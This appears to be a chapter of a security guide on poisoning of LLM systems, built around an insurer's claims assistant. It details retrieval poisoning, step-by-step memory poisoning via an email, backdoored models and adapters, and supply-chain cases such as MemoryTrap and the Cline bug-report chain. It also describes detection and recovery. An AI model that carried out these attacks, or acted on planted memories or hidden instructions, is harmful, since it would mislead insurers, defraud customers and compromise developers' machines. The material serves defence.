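*PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 study by Zou and colleagues, built each planted passage from two parts. One part was there to get the passage retrieved, and in the simplest version it was the target question itself. The other part, written by a language model, supported the wrong answer. The attacker didn't need access to the retriever's parameters. The study planted five passages per question in collections of millions. Huang and colleagues report that the attack produced the attacker's chosen answer nearly 90% of the time, and that common defences performed poorly.

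The proportion of poisoned text was therefore tiny, but the number of passages the retriever returned matters more. In the standard setup, that number was also five, so the attacker's text could fill every place and leave the model with nothing genuine to compare it with. An assistant that always loads the customer's actual policy, whatever the search returns, would be harder to attack.

Zou and colleagues also chose the target questions in advance. The repairer can guess that customers will ask about slow leaks, but he can't predict every email. He could plant a long document covering many versions of the question, much as the EchoLeak researchers covered many topics in one email. The software would split it into passages, each of which could be retrieved separately.

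The models in the 2024 study, which included GPT-4 and PaLM 2, are now several generations old. Newer models are much better at ignoring hidden instructions, but this helps little against a false report that contains no instruction, because RAG is meant to make the model rely on what it retrieves. The browser-agent tests by Chen and colleagues also suggest that attackers can still manipulate an agent's answers more easily than its actions. Those attacks were injections, so they are only indirect evidence about false documents.

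Poisoned content can also spread inside the store. Huang and colleagues describe work by Anichkov and colleagues on systems that save their own answers where later searches will find them. In those systems, retrieval poisoning combined with prompt injection had a high success rate with very little planted text. If the claims assistant quotes the false report in a letter and the insurer files the letter, the store then holds two passages with the false claim that slow leaks are covered, and deleting the report removes only one of them.

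A semantic cache creates a similar problem. It stores earlier answers so that an application can reuse them when a new question has a similar embedding, which saves the cost of running the model again. Respan notes that OWASP's 2026 entry on vector and embedding weaknesses covers such caches along with RAG and agent memory. A wrong answer about slow leaks in the cache could go to every customer who asks something similar, even after the insurer has cleaned the document store.

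### How one instruction outlives its session

Agent memory is a document store that the agent helps to write, so an attacker can add to it without access to the database. Suppose a customer working with the repairer emails the claims assistant an ordinary claim for a burst pipe. In the email, the customer says that the repairer's firm is on the insurer's approved list and asks the assistant to note this for future claims.

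1. The assistant handles the burst pipe correctly. It also saves a summary, which includes the sentence "This repairer is on the approved list."
2. The session ends, and the email leaves the context window.
3. Two months later, another customer sends in one of the repairer's invoices. The search returns the saved note because it concerns the same firm.
4. The model reads the note as part of the insurer's own records and advises the claims handler that no inspection is necessary.

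The email was a prompt injection because it made the assistant save a note the insurer would not have wanted. That note is poisoned data, and it works even if the model never sees another malicious instruction. It is also harder to recognise than the email because the assistant wrote it in its own neutral words. Monitoring the first session for harmful actions would have shown only a valid claim and a correct payment.

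*Hidden in Memory* calls this delayed attack sleeper memory poisoning. In the paper's version, a document, web page or code repository makes an assistant store an invented memory about the user, which can lie dormant and then affect several later conversations. This takes one more step than poisoning a document store, because the assistant must save the text before it can retrieve it and act on it. If each of the three steps worked 80% of the time, the attack would succeed about 51% of the time (0.8³). But the saving step only has to work once, and each related claim that arrives afterwards is another chance for the assistant to retrieve the saved entry and act on it.

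Live in the Future reports on a 2026 University of Virginia study that distinguishes planting an instruction for later from corrupting stored information. The researchers tried both attacks on the state of the current session, long-term memory, and the files that define an agent's skills. Three of the strategies succeeded more than half the time against Gemini 3 Flash. Google has since released the Gemini 4 models, and success rates against those may be higher or lower.

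Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark of 1,227 hand-checked cases and ran it on ten model families. It covers four types of attack, three ways of getting text into memory and three kinds of memory system. Varying the memory system is useful because two companies with the same model may save and search entries quite differently.

Some kinds of false memory may last longer than others. Wang (2026) planted different kinds of content in conversations with Llama-3.1-8B and checked whether it still had an effect ten turns later. Planted preferences and instructions persisted in all ten runs, while the model had corrected the false facts in all ten. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the persistence rate of preferences and instructions is about 72% to 100%. The model is also small and old. A model can correct a false fact only if it has other information to check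 it against. Pretraining may supply the capital of France, but not the list of repairers a particular insurer has approved.

Wang also ran a chain of five agents. Contamination with a planted preference rose from 25% to 75% as the agents passed their work along. This matters for companies whose agents share a memory. An early public draft of OWASP's entry on agent memory describes an attacker planting a false refund policy in a customer service system's shared memory, which other agents then consult, repeating the mistake.

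The same draft also describes a scenario that involves no hidden text. An attacker keeps telling a travel company's assistant the same false price for a flight until its memory is full of matching records, and the assistant then accepts the price as valid. Each message looks like one from a mistaken customer, so checking messages individually would probably let them all through.

Companies have already used memory poisoning for marketing. According to Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning*, Microsoft's security researchers documented 50 attempts linked to 31 companies over 60 days, and published their findings in February 2026. Typically, a button on a company's website offers to summarise the page with the visitor's AI assistant. The button opens the assistant with a pre-filled prompt that also tells it to remember the company as a trusted source, so that later recommendations favour it. The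 figures show that ordinary businesses with no particular skill in attacking computers find the technique worth trying, but not how many assistants saved the instruction or changed their advice.

John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's agentic list, thinks memory poisoning will become more important because companies increasingly adapt agents through memory instead of retraining them. He argues in *Agentic Security* (2026) that this moves the risks of fine-tuning from controlled training pipelines into running systems. The home insurer might review a fine-tuning dataset for weeks before using it, but nobody reviews the entries its assistant writes to memory after every email. However, the insurer can delete a bad memory entry in seconds once it finds it, which it can't do with a backdoor learned in training.

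### Models, adapters and packages from outside

A company that downloads an AI component may receive something the attacker has already altered. The danger depends on what the component contains.

| Component | What the attacker alters | When it acts | Whether questioning the model would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The parameters, also called weights | When the model answers a relevant input | Only if a tester happens to use such an input |
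| Model file | Instructions that run when software opens the file | On loading | No, since the model may answer normally |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights | When the company runs the model with the adapter | Only if the adapter is attached and the input is relevant |
| Package or tool server | Ordinary code, or text it sends to the model | On installation or use | No, if testers examine the model alone |

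An attacker can change a model's weights without training it on poisoned data. OWASP's 2025 entry on data and model poisoning cites PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration by the company Mithril Security. Its researchers edited an open model's weights so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, and left its other answers almost unchanged. They published it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a name one letter away from the real developer's. Attackers may not need a lookalike name. Check Point, a security company, says that in late 2023 researchers found they could write directly to data stores belonging to Meta's Llama 2 because of unsecured programming interfaces.

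A model can also change hands several times after its developer releases it, as people merge it with other models, convert it to other file formats or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Respan notes that an attacker can tamper with a model through the sites that offer merges and conversions, without touching the company's own code. The description published with a model may state where it came from, but this isn't proof, because anyone can write a description.

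A malicious model file is closer to a conventional virus. Some model files use pickle, a Python format that stores an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it. Those steps can include running any command, so opening the file may be enough to give an attacker control of the computer before the model produces any output. OWASP describes this as a risk beyond data poisoning, which is right because the model inside the file may be sound.

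An adapter lets a company customise a large model without storing a second full copy. The commonest type, LoRA, leaves the original weights *W* alone and adds the product of two much smaller tables of numbers, *B* and *A*. Leaving out a scaling constant, the model then uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the adapter adds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. An adapter this small is easy to share, but it can alter the model's behaviour on any input. If the insurer downloads an adapter that improves its model's reading of scanned invoices, someone could have trained a backdoor into it. Even a careful check of the original model's file would not reveal the backdoor, because it is in the adapter.

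*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that harmful weights can't send data anywhere by themselves. A model on an isolated machine can't contact an attacker. The surrounding software has to supply network access or a payment tool, so the limits on tool calls that contain a deceived model also contain a backdoored one.

Packages and tool servers are part of that surrounding software, and they often have their own access. A malicious package can run ordinary code with the user's permissions. A tool server can also send text to the model in its descriptions or results. Sotiropoulos describes a tool for the code-sharing site GitHub that returns a list of projects with suggested next steps. The agent treats the suggestions as part of its workflow and carries them out with its own credentials, which could lead to a project being deleted or its contents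 copied.

A tool that appears safe when approved can still cause harm later. Huang and colleagues describe tool definitions with hidden commands that activate only after the agent has used the tool a certain number of times, so a short trial would not reveal them. They also describe MCPoison, a flaw in the code editor Cursor. After a user had approved a tool's configuration once, an attacker could change it and keep running code on the user's machine.

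### MemoryTrap, from a package to a poisoned memory

In 2026, Cisco researchers found and demonstrated a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that let an attack get from a malicious package into the agent's memory. They named it MemoryTrap. This account comes from OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), whose author worked on the Cisco research and co-leads the agentic list's entry on memory.

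A developer copies a project from a public repository and asks Claude Code for help with it. The agent finds that some packages the project needs aren't installed, and offers to install them through npm, the standard installer for JavaScript software. The suggestion is normal and useful, and the developer approves it.

One of the packages contains the attacker's payload, which spreads beyond the project folder to Claude Code's persistent memory and global hooks configuration. Hooks are scripts that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in its work, and global hooks apply to every project. At the time, Claude Code copied the user's memories into the system prompt, so the attacker's text had the same authority as the developer's own instructions.

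The developer's only mistake was approving one installation, but the effect lasted after they closed the session, opened a different project or restarted the computer. Deleting the original project would not have ended it, because the altered memory and hooks were stored elsewhere.

MemoryTrap starts with ordinary malware. Once a malicious package can run code on a developer's machine, it can steal files directly and has little need to persuade a model of anything, so it is fair to object to treating MemoryTrap as a new way in. But the poisoned memory gives an attacker a way to stay, because a sentence in a memory file looks like a user's preference and virus scanners check for harmful code rather than bad advice. An attacker could use it to make the agent recommend weak security settings in every program it writes, including the payment tool of an insurer's claims assistant.

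Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. OWASP's author calls this the right fix for the path the researchers had found. The change reduced the authority of a poisoned memory but didn't correct its content, and it didn't affect hooks, which don't depend on the system prompt. A developer who had installed such a package would still need to inspect both the memories and the hooks.

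### Where OWASP files these cases

OWASP's article describes MemoryTrap as persistent prompt injection and as a clear case of memory and context poisoning. Both descriptions are accurate because they refer to different stages of the same attack, and OWASP has entries for each.

In the agentic list, entry ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, most specifically covers the corruption of anything an agent consults later. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* places three quite different cases under it: the false flight prices, data leaking between customers through a shared vector store, and lasting attacks on the memory of Google's Gemini. In Sotiropoulos's slides from January 2026, an overview marked as a release candidate calls the entry "Memory & Context Injection", while a later slide uses "Poisoning".

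In the LLM list, an attack through memory can fall under several headings, as can a planted document. According to Respan, the 2026 prompt injection entry lists persistent memory as a possible source of injection. SC Media reports that the vector entry also covers AI memory, as well as weak separation between customers, which may let one customer infer the contents of another's documents.

| Case | 2026 LLM list | Agentic list |
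|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant misbehave once | Prompt Injection (LLM01) | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) |
| An email makes it save a false note that affects later claims | Prompt Injection, then Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) | Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) |
| A false report with no instructions sits in the document store | Data and Model Poisoning | Memory and Context Poisoning |
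| The report's wording exploits the similarity search | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) as well | Memory and Context Poisoning |
| A downloaded model or adapter contains a backdoor | Supply Chain (LLM04) and Data and Model Poisoning | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) |
| A model file runs code, or a tool server is malicious | Supply Chain | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |

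The table classifies these cases by the published scope of each OWASP entry, but some could reasonably go under a different entry. OWASP itself blurs the boundary between poisoning and prompt injection. In one attack scenario from its 2025 poisoning entry, an attacker biases a model's output by tampering with training data "or using prompt injection techniques", and the scenario doesn't require anything to be saved.

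Both lists apply to the claims assistant, so the insurer can't choose a single entry for each incident by deciding which list covers it. The insurer would lose less information by recording how the text got in and what it left behind in separate fields.

The second field is more urgent after an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that a backdoored model, a poisoned memory and a one-off injection can all produce the same sequence of tool calls, although each leaves different evidence and needs a different repair. If the claims assistant waives an inspection it should have required, replacing the model will remove a backdoor in its weights but not a false note in memory, and deleting the customer's email will remove neither.

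## Protecting data and models from poisoning

Most of OWASP's advice on poisoning concerns the period before training, because keeping bad data out of a model is much easier than finding its effects afterwards. OWASP's 2025 entry on data and model poisoning lists ten recommendations. Some involve records and access, such as tracking where data came from, vetting the companies that supply it and keeping old versions of every dataset. Others aim to detect poisoning by screening data for anomalies, monitoring training and attacking the finished model in tests.

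The entry also recommends storing information from users in a vector database, so that a company can change it without retraining the model. If the home insurer stored repairers' reports this way instead of training on them, a false report would take effect sooner but be much easier to remove. The easier removal usually outweighs the earlier effect.

Companies can find more detail in OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Risks & Mitigations 2026* (2026). According to OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative*, the guide lists 21 risks, including poisoning, and gives defences for each in three tiers, from foundational to advanced. Labels show whether each defence is for companies that build their systems, companies that buy them, or both. OWASP's AI Exchange explains how individual controls work, mainly in *3. Development-time threats*.

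### Provenance, signatures and bills of materials

OWASP suggests recording the origin, version, processing steps and owner of each dataset and model. The insurer could also record the repairer, the claims handler and the date for every claim in its fine-tuning data. This wouldn't stop a dishonest repairer from planting bad examples, but once the insurer suspected one of his claims, it could use the records to find the other 259.

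The record should include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. Hashes prevent split-view poisoning, which exploits datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content. OWASP's example is LAION-400M, a collection of links to images. Someone who gains control of an address can replace the image after the dataset's makers have checked it, but a company that compares hashes will reject the replacement. Hashes don't help against frontrunning, in which an attacker changes a page just before the dataset's makers copy it, because the makers then compute the hash from the poisoned version.

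A digital signature also shows who published a file. OWASP points out that a model needs its configuration, its code and the files that convert text into tokens to run, so the signature should cover these as well as the weights. A valid signature means that the holder of a particular key released these files and that nobody has changed them since. The model may still be poisoned, because a developer that unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages can sign the result correctly, and so can an impostor with a lookalike name.

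An AI bill of materials collects such records for a whole application. The 2025 entry recommends CycloneDX, an OWASP format for these inventories, and OWASP offers a free tool that generates them. For agents, the AI Exchange recommends listing tool servers, software packages and configuration files as well as models, and refusing to deploy anything that differs from the approved list. This check would catch a tool whose configuration changed after approval, as in the MCPoison attack. It works less well for a tool that runs on the supplier's own servers, because the insurer can check the tool's description but not its code.

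All these records are useful only if people fill them in honestly and completely. A well-formatted bill of materials won't help if the supplier doesn't know where its data came from.

### Checking suppliers and downloaded models

OWASP advises companies to look at how a supplier tests its products, who can change its models, how it handles reported flaws and whether it tells customers about incidents. Companies can make some of these practices contractual obligations. The most useful term for the insurer might be advance notice of any change to the model, because a test of last month's version is little evidence of how its replacement will behave.

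Popularity is a poor substitute for these checks. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* describes a Hugging Face repository that topped the site's trending list in May 2026 while carrying an infostealer, a program that steals passwords and other private data. The infostealer ran when someone used the loader supplied with the model.

A company can avoid one form of this attack by choosing a file format, such as safetensors, that stores a model's numbers without executable code. It must also check the code that accompanies the model, as the loader attack shows. OWASP recommends scanning files for suspicious commands before opening them, then running the model in an isolated environment and watching for unexpected network connections. SecureFlag's *Understanding GenAI Data Security Risks* (2026) repeats an OWASP example of a seemingly harmless model that, when loaded, takes cloud credentials from the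 computer's settings and sends them out. Testing such a model on an isolated machine with no credentials would prevent it from stealing any during the test.

These precautions work against malicious code. A backdoor in the weights doesn't need any, so the file can pass every scan.

### Screening the claims files

The practitioner rharang complained that OWASP's 2025 entry left out control over who can change training data. The AI Exchange does cover this, recommending separate areas for collecting data, preparing it and training on it, with access only for people who need it. This would make it harder for an intruder or dishonest employee to alter old decisions, but it wouldn't stop the repairer, who relies on bad decisions by the insurer's own staff.

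OWASP recommends looking for anomalous examples before training. Software can look for text that differs statistically from the rest. It can also run each example through a model and group the examples by the internal activity they produce, since those with a backdoor trigger may form their own cluster. Another method, Reject on Negative Impact, measures how individual examples affect the model's performance and removes those that reduce it.

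OWASP suggests two thresholds, one for removing extreme cases and a lower one for sending examples to a person for review. The insurer would need the lower one because some honest claims are unusual. If the software removed every claim involving lead pipes, the assistant would become worse at handling them.

The poisoning experiments cast doubt on all three methods. Sun and colleagues used one language model to write poisoned examples and another to score how natural they sounded, then kept the best. A search for odd text would probably miss many of these. Measuring performance is no more promising, because their poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests. Judging each example separately can mislead, because Clarke and colleagues' poisoned lists looked harmless and worked only in combination with clean ones.

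For the insurer, rechecking decisions may work better than searching for strange text. The repairer's plan put 260 wrongly paid claims among 20,000. If experienced staff reviewed 500 files at random, they could expect to see six or seven of his, and the chance of seeing at least one would be

1 − (1 − 260/20,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%.

The sample would also contain honest mistakes, perhaps ten if handlers get 2% of claims wrong. Those mistakes should involve many repairers, so six errors connected with one firm would stand out, provided the records named the firm. With only 90 poisoned files, the sample would contain about two of them, which a reviewer could easily attribute to chance.

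Some of OWASP's other suggestions are harder to recommend, such as adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. This barely weakened the fine-tuning backdoor in Souly's study and helped create the backdoor in Clarke's.

OWASP also suggests splitting the training data randomly among several models and ignoring any model that disagrees with the others. This can isolate a few poisoned examples, but OWASP warns that it becomes less effective as their number grows. If the insurer split its files randomly among five models, each would receive about 52 of the repairer's claims, and all five might learn the same error. Keeping each repairer's claims together would be better, because the other four models could then outvote the one trained on his invoices. The insurer would have to pay for five models, each trained on fewer claims.

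Sun and colleagues found a measure that requires fewer resources. Fine-tuning software commonly scores a model only on the answer in each example, but their attack became much less successful when they also scored the model on the request. The attack biased the model on one kind of writing task without using a trigger, so the insurer would need to test separately whether the change also weakens a backdoor.

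### Restricting document stores and memory

OWASP says the controls for training data also apply to a document store, since both influence what the model does. The insurer can't refuse all documents from outsiders, but it can decide who may add or change each type of document and which searches may return it.

The insurer could keep policy wording in a section of the database that only two named employees can edit, and each claim's papers in a section that is searched only for queries about that claim. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends strict partitions, mainly to stop information leaking between tenants, the separate customers or groups that share a database. Partitions also limit how far poisoned content can spread. The fraudster's invoice with the hidden payment notice would come up only in searches about the fraudster's own claim, not in searches about the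 policyholder's burst pipe.

The insurer could keep some of the benefit of notes from similar claims by having a person check useful ones and copy them to a shared section that the assistant can read but not change.

The same OWASP entry recommends tools that detect hidden text before a document enters the store. Software could compare the words it extracts from an invoice with the words visible on the page, and hold the file if they differ. That would catch white text on a white background, but not the repairer's false report, which contains no hidden text.

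An intruder could also alter a document's embedding without changing its text, so that the document appears in the wrong searches. FINOS, a financial-industry group that publishes a framework for governing AI, notes that malicious changes are hard to spot because embeddings are long lists of numbers. The insurer could detect such tampering by recomputing a sample of embeddings from the original text with the same embedding model and comparing them with the stored ones.

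Agent memory needs better records because the assistant writes much of it. OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* recommends storing the source, writer, time and partition of each entry, checking entries before they enter the context window, and quarantining any that fail. For example, the false note that a repairer is on the approved list looks like the insurer's own knowledge if its record names only the assistant as the writer. If the record also names the customer's email as the source, a simple rule can prevent the assistant from waiving an inspection because of the note.

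OWASP acknowledges that distinguishing legitimate memory updates from poisoned ones is still difficult at scale. It relies on restricting who can read and write each section of memory to reduce the damage when detection fails. The insurer could apply this by having the assistant look up approved repairers in a protected list, never in its memory.

### Looking for a backdoor before release

Before releasing a newly fine-tuned model, the insurer will want to know whether it contains anything harmful, but ordinary benchmarks can't reveal this. In Sun's study, poisoned models' scores on three standard tests differed from the original's by at most 3.4 percentage points, and harmless fine-tuning could easily change a score by as much.

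A bias is easier to find than a backdoor because it appears without a secret trigger. The insurer could compare which repairers the old and new models recommend for the same claims. The tests must include every type of job the assistant handles, since Sun's poisoned models behaved almost normally outside the chosen task. If the bias appeared in 38.8% of answers, the average in that study, the assistant would recommend the dishonest firm in about eight of 20 test claims involving lead pipes.

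To expose a backdoor, a tester has to guess its trigger. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters, so trying them all at a million a day would take nearly 400,000 years. A trigger can also be a topic or a combination of inputs. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on models that read both images and text, in which inputs that seem harmless separately cause harm together. An assistant with such a backdoor might misbehave only when a claim contained both a certain photograph and a certain phrase.

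The tester may be able to set off a backdoor without the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could set off the backdoors it examined, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But in Souly's language-switching model, strings that looked like the trigger had no effect. An attacker can also train a model to ignore strings that resemble the trigger, so failing to set off a backdoor with similar words is weak evidence that the model has none.

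Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner published in 2026, tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes it, the scanner works in three steps:

1. It attempts to extract poisoned training examples that the model has memorised.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in them.
3. It ranks these as possible triggers, using their effects on the model's output and on its attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token affects the processing of others.

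The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

This is a good result for a method that isn't given the trigger in advance. The false-alarm figure is less certain than it looks, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 tested. The scanner also looks mainly for fixed triggers and may miss ones that vary or depend on context.

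*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one of the scanner's assumptions on such a trigger. The model had a backdoor that responded to users who seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, which wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

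This wasn't a test of the complete scanner, and a defender could generate many more samples. At the same rate, 10,000 would include about 20 related ones. Recognising them is harder than generating them, because an insurer wouldn't know whether Harry Potter, lead pipes or something else was the clue, whereas the model that sorted the 512 samples had been told what to look for. The researchers' own scoring method ranked the question second out of 512, but the samples ranked first and third were meaningless numbers and arithmetic.

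Another approach is to detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports experiments in which simple classifiers detected from a model's internal activity that it was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%, sometimes without any examples of the hidden trigger. Researchers had built these backdoored models themselves, and the internal activity of an attacker's model might be different. The insurer could use such a monitor only on a model whose internal activity it can read.

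Developers can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. The AI Exchange recommends pruning, which deletes parts of a model that aren't needed for its normal work, and further training on clean data. It also describes Selective Amnesia, which trains a model on randomly labelled data to erase what it has learned, then restores its normal abilities with correct examples. This needs as little as 0.1% of the original training data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was about 30 times faster than training from scratch. Recognising ten digits is much simpler than assessing insurance claims, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on an LLM.

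*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training removed backdoors from language models more effectively, and didn't require knowing the trigger. But a survey of fine-tuning security by Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. Results also varied with the type of model and its existing safety training. The insurer would therefore have to test any removal method on its own model, and without knowing the trigger it couldn't be sure that the method had worked.

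### What a buyer can't inspect

The insurer has much more control over the data it adds to the claims assistant than over the model it bought.

| Part of the assistant | What the insurer can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Check decisions, restrict changes, keep versions, remove bad files | Whether harmless-looking examples combine to create a backdoor |
| Document store and memory | Control writing and searching, trace entries, delete them | Whether a plausible statement from outside is true |
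| Supplier and model version | Compare suppliers, require notice of changes, verify signatures | Whether the supplier's own statements are complete |
| Bought model's pretraining data | Ask what the developer collected and how it screened it | Almost everything about individual documents |

Even if a developer shared its pretraining data, customers couldn't check it all for poisoning, because none could read trillions of tokens. OWASP says a buyer can't protect a model's parameters while someone else is creating them. The buyer can still check suppliers, treat the finished model with methods such as pruning or fine-tuning on clean data, compare it with other models, and limit the harm it can do if it behaves badly.

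Fine-tuning on clean data is the treatment the insurer is most likely to use anyway. Training on correct claims decisions might weaken a backdoor that approves bad claims, because those decisions contradict it, but it would probably do little to a backdoor that leaks data when a particular company's name appears.

If the insurer uses the model through a supplier's online service, it may not be able to prune or scan the model. It can ask to stay on a fixed version and run the same test claims every week to detect unannounced changes. For large claims, it could compare the answer with one from another developer's model. Two developers are unlikely to have the same dishonest contractor, but they may well have trained on the same poisoned web pages, so agreement between their models doesn't prove that both are clean.

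This leaves the limits on the assistant's tools as the main protection against poisoned pretraining data.

### Recovering the claims assistant

Suppose an auditor notices the repairer's unusual name for a pressure test in several wrongly paid claims, then finds his false report in the document store. The insurer must then repair the store, the memory and the model, and correct the decisions they influenced. The AI Exchange's recommendations on quarantine, version control and logs provide most of what the insurer needs.

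1. **Stop the harm and keep the evidence.** The insurer turns off automatic payments and has staff decide claims without the assistant's advice. It copies the document store, memory, logs and model before changing anything, because deleting the report immediately could remove the only record of when it arrived and which answers used it.

2. **Quarantine the repairer's material and everything made from it.** This includes his reports and invoices, their embeddings, cached answers, letters that quote them and notes in memory. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, says that companies' records rarely link embeddings to their sources. If the insurer has no such links, it will have to search for the firm's name and the false statement, and may miss a summary that puts either in different words.

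3. **Restore the store and memory.** Going back to last year's copy would remove the poison but also a year of genuine notes. OWASP recommends an append-only log of memory changes, to which software can add but whose earlier entries it can't alter. The insurer could rebuild the memory from this log, leaving out the poisoned entries and checking any later ones that relied on them. It should also rebuild the search index and empty the cache of stored answers.

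4. **Replace the model if it trained on the bad claims.** Dataset versions show which rounds of fine-tuning included them. The insurer can temporarily return to a model from before the first poisoned claim, then remove or correct those claims and fine-tune again, starting from the developer's original model. Continuing to train the poisoned model would be cheaper, but the insurer would then have to show that the backdoor had gone.

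5. **Test again with the known trigger.** The insurer takes slow-leak claims that the policy excludes and runs each one with and without the phrase. If 300 tests with the phrase produce no wrongful approval, a failure rate of 1% or more on similar claims is unlikely, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The tests should also vary the wording and include other policy exclusions, in case the auditor found only part of the attack.

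6. **Correct past decisions.** Staff review the claims that the affected model handled, starting with those that mention the firm or the phrase. They correct wrong decisions before those files can enter another training dataset.

Knowing the trigger also makes it easier to examine a model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Using the known trigger, the researchers found internal features that separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. Some of the features that recognised the trigger didn't control the switch, but suppressing certain other features could prevent it. An investigator who turns off a feature therefore still has to check the model's answers.

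The fourth step works only if the insurer has kept a clean version. The repairer planted examples for a year, so an insurer that deletes datasets and models after six months would have no version from before the poisoning. It could still start again from the developer's model, but it would have to work out which claims to exclude without older data for comparison.

Keeping versions for longer also means holding more personal information about customers, which privacy law may require the insurer to delete. This includes backups of embeddings, from which research cited by OWASP recovered up to 92% of short texts exactly. The insurer could keep less personal data by removing names and account numbers from old training files. It would need to keep the repairer's identity, or a code for it, so that the auditor could connect the bad claims.

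## Applying the controls from design to retirement

An insurer can recover from poisoned claims files only if it has kept old datasets, models and logs, so it has to decide to keep them before anything goes wrong. Many other controls also depend on early decisions. For example, it is easy to build a payment tool that can't accept a stranger's account number, but awkward to add that restriction once other software relies on the tool.

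OWASP intends its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) to cover a system's whole life, from data collection to retirement. But it describes AISVS as a catalogue of technical requirements, not a governance framework, so the home insurer has to decide who approves each stage of its claims assistant. In this example, the head of claims owns the assistant and is accountable for its results, while the head of security can stop the project at any stage. The same person shouldn't do both jobs, because the head of claims has the most to gain from launching on time.

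| Stage | Main control | Threat | Property protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Remove or restrict dangerous combinations of inputs and actions | Prompt injection | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Data preparation | Trace claims files and recheck a sample | Data poisoning | Integrity |
| Building | Enforce permissions and payment rules in ordinary code | Prompt injection, backdoors | Confidentiality, integrity |
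| Testing | Attack every input through its normal route | Both | All three |
| Release | Set failure limits in advance and start small | Both | All three |
| Operation | Cap usage, keep logs and respond to alerts | Attacks that testing missed, floods of requests | All three |
| Incident response | Stop the assistant, revoke its credentials and remove planted text | Both | All three |
| Retirement | Close accounts and delete stored data and copies | Stolen credentials, poisoned memory passed to a successor | Confidentiality, integrity |

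### Planning: pairing inputs with actions

MITRE's widely used catalogue of software weaknesses lists architecture and design among the phases that can introduce prompt injection. The insurer can therefore find many of its problems before anyone writes code.

The insurer starts by listing each input the model will read and who can write it. Anyone can write claim emails and attachments. Repairers write reports, and suppliers write tool descriptions and results. The assistant writes its own memory, and employees write the policy documents and the system prompt. Because memory can contain customers' words, the insurer should rank each input by the least trusted person whose words can end up in it.

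It then lists what the assistant can do, how much harm each action could cause and whether staff could undo it.

| Action | Worst likely result | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search policy documents | A large computing bill | No, but a spending cap limits it |
| Read a customer's file | Private data enters the context window | Yes, if none of it leaves |
| Send an email | A stranger receives a customer's details | No |
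| Pay up to £200 | A fraudster receives the money | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly |
| Save a memory | A false note affects later claims | Yes, once someone finds it |
| Advise a claims handler | The insurer pays a large claim that the policy excludes | Sometimes |

Five inputs and six actions make 30 pairs. The insurer starts with inputs that outsiders can write and actions that are hard to undo, which produces four paths that need a control:

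- An email could make the assistant reply with another customer's details, so the insurer limits each search to the sender's own file.
- An invoice could redirect a payment, so the payment tool takes the account number only from the insurer's records.
- A repairer's report could lead to bad advice on a large claim, so the handler sees the policy clause and needs a second source, such as photographs.
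- A tool description could make the assistant send a customer's file to the supplier, so the address checker can receive only an address.

Training data doesn't need its own set of pairs, because the insurer should assume that a backdoor could affect any of the actions.

Reviewing inputs and actions only in pairs misses attacks with several steps. An email can affect next month's claims if the insurer's assistant saves text from it to memory, a seemingly harmless action, and later reads that memory as input. The insurer can find such paths by listing where each action writes data and checking where the assistant reads that data back.

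*The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), a blog post about a draft of AISVS, describes a longer attack chain. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could compromise releases of Cline, an AI coding tool, through the title of a bug report. The title made the model that sorted bug reports install a malicious package. The package corrupted a store of reusable build files, which gave the attacker a route to the credentials for publishing Cline's software. A plan that checked only whether bug reports could lead directly to a software release would have missed this chain.

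The planning record is a threat model, which lists each path, its control, the person responsible and the remaining risk. The LLM and agentic Top 10 lists are useful for finding missing threats. *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026), from the security consultancy Blueinfy, recommends giving developers the AISVS requirements as a questionnaire at this stage. The questionnaire includes a question about how the application keeps prompts, context and memory separate between users.

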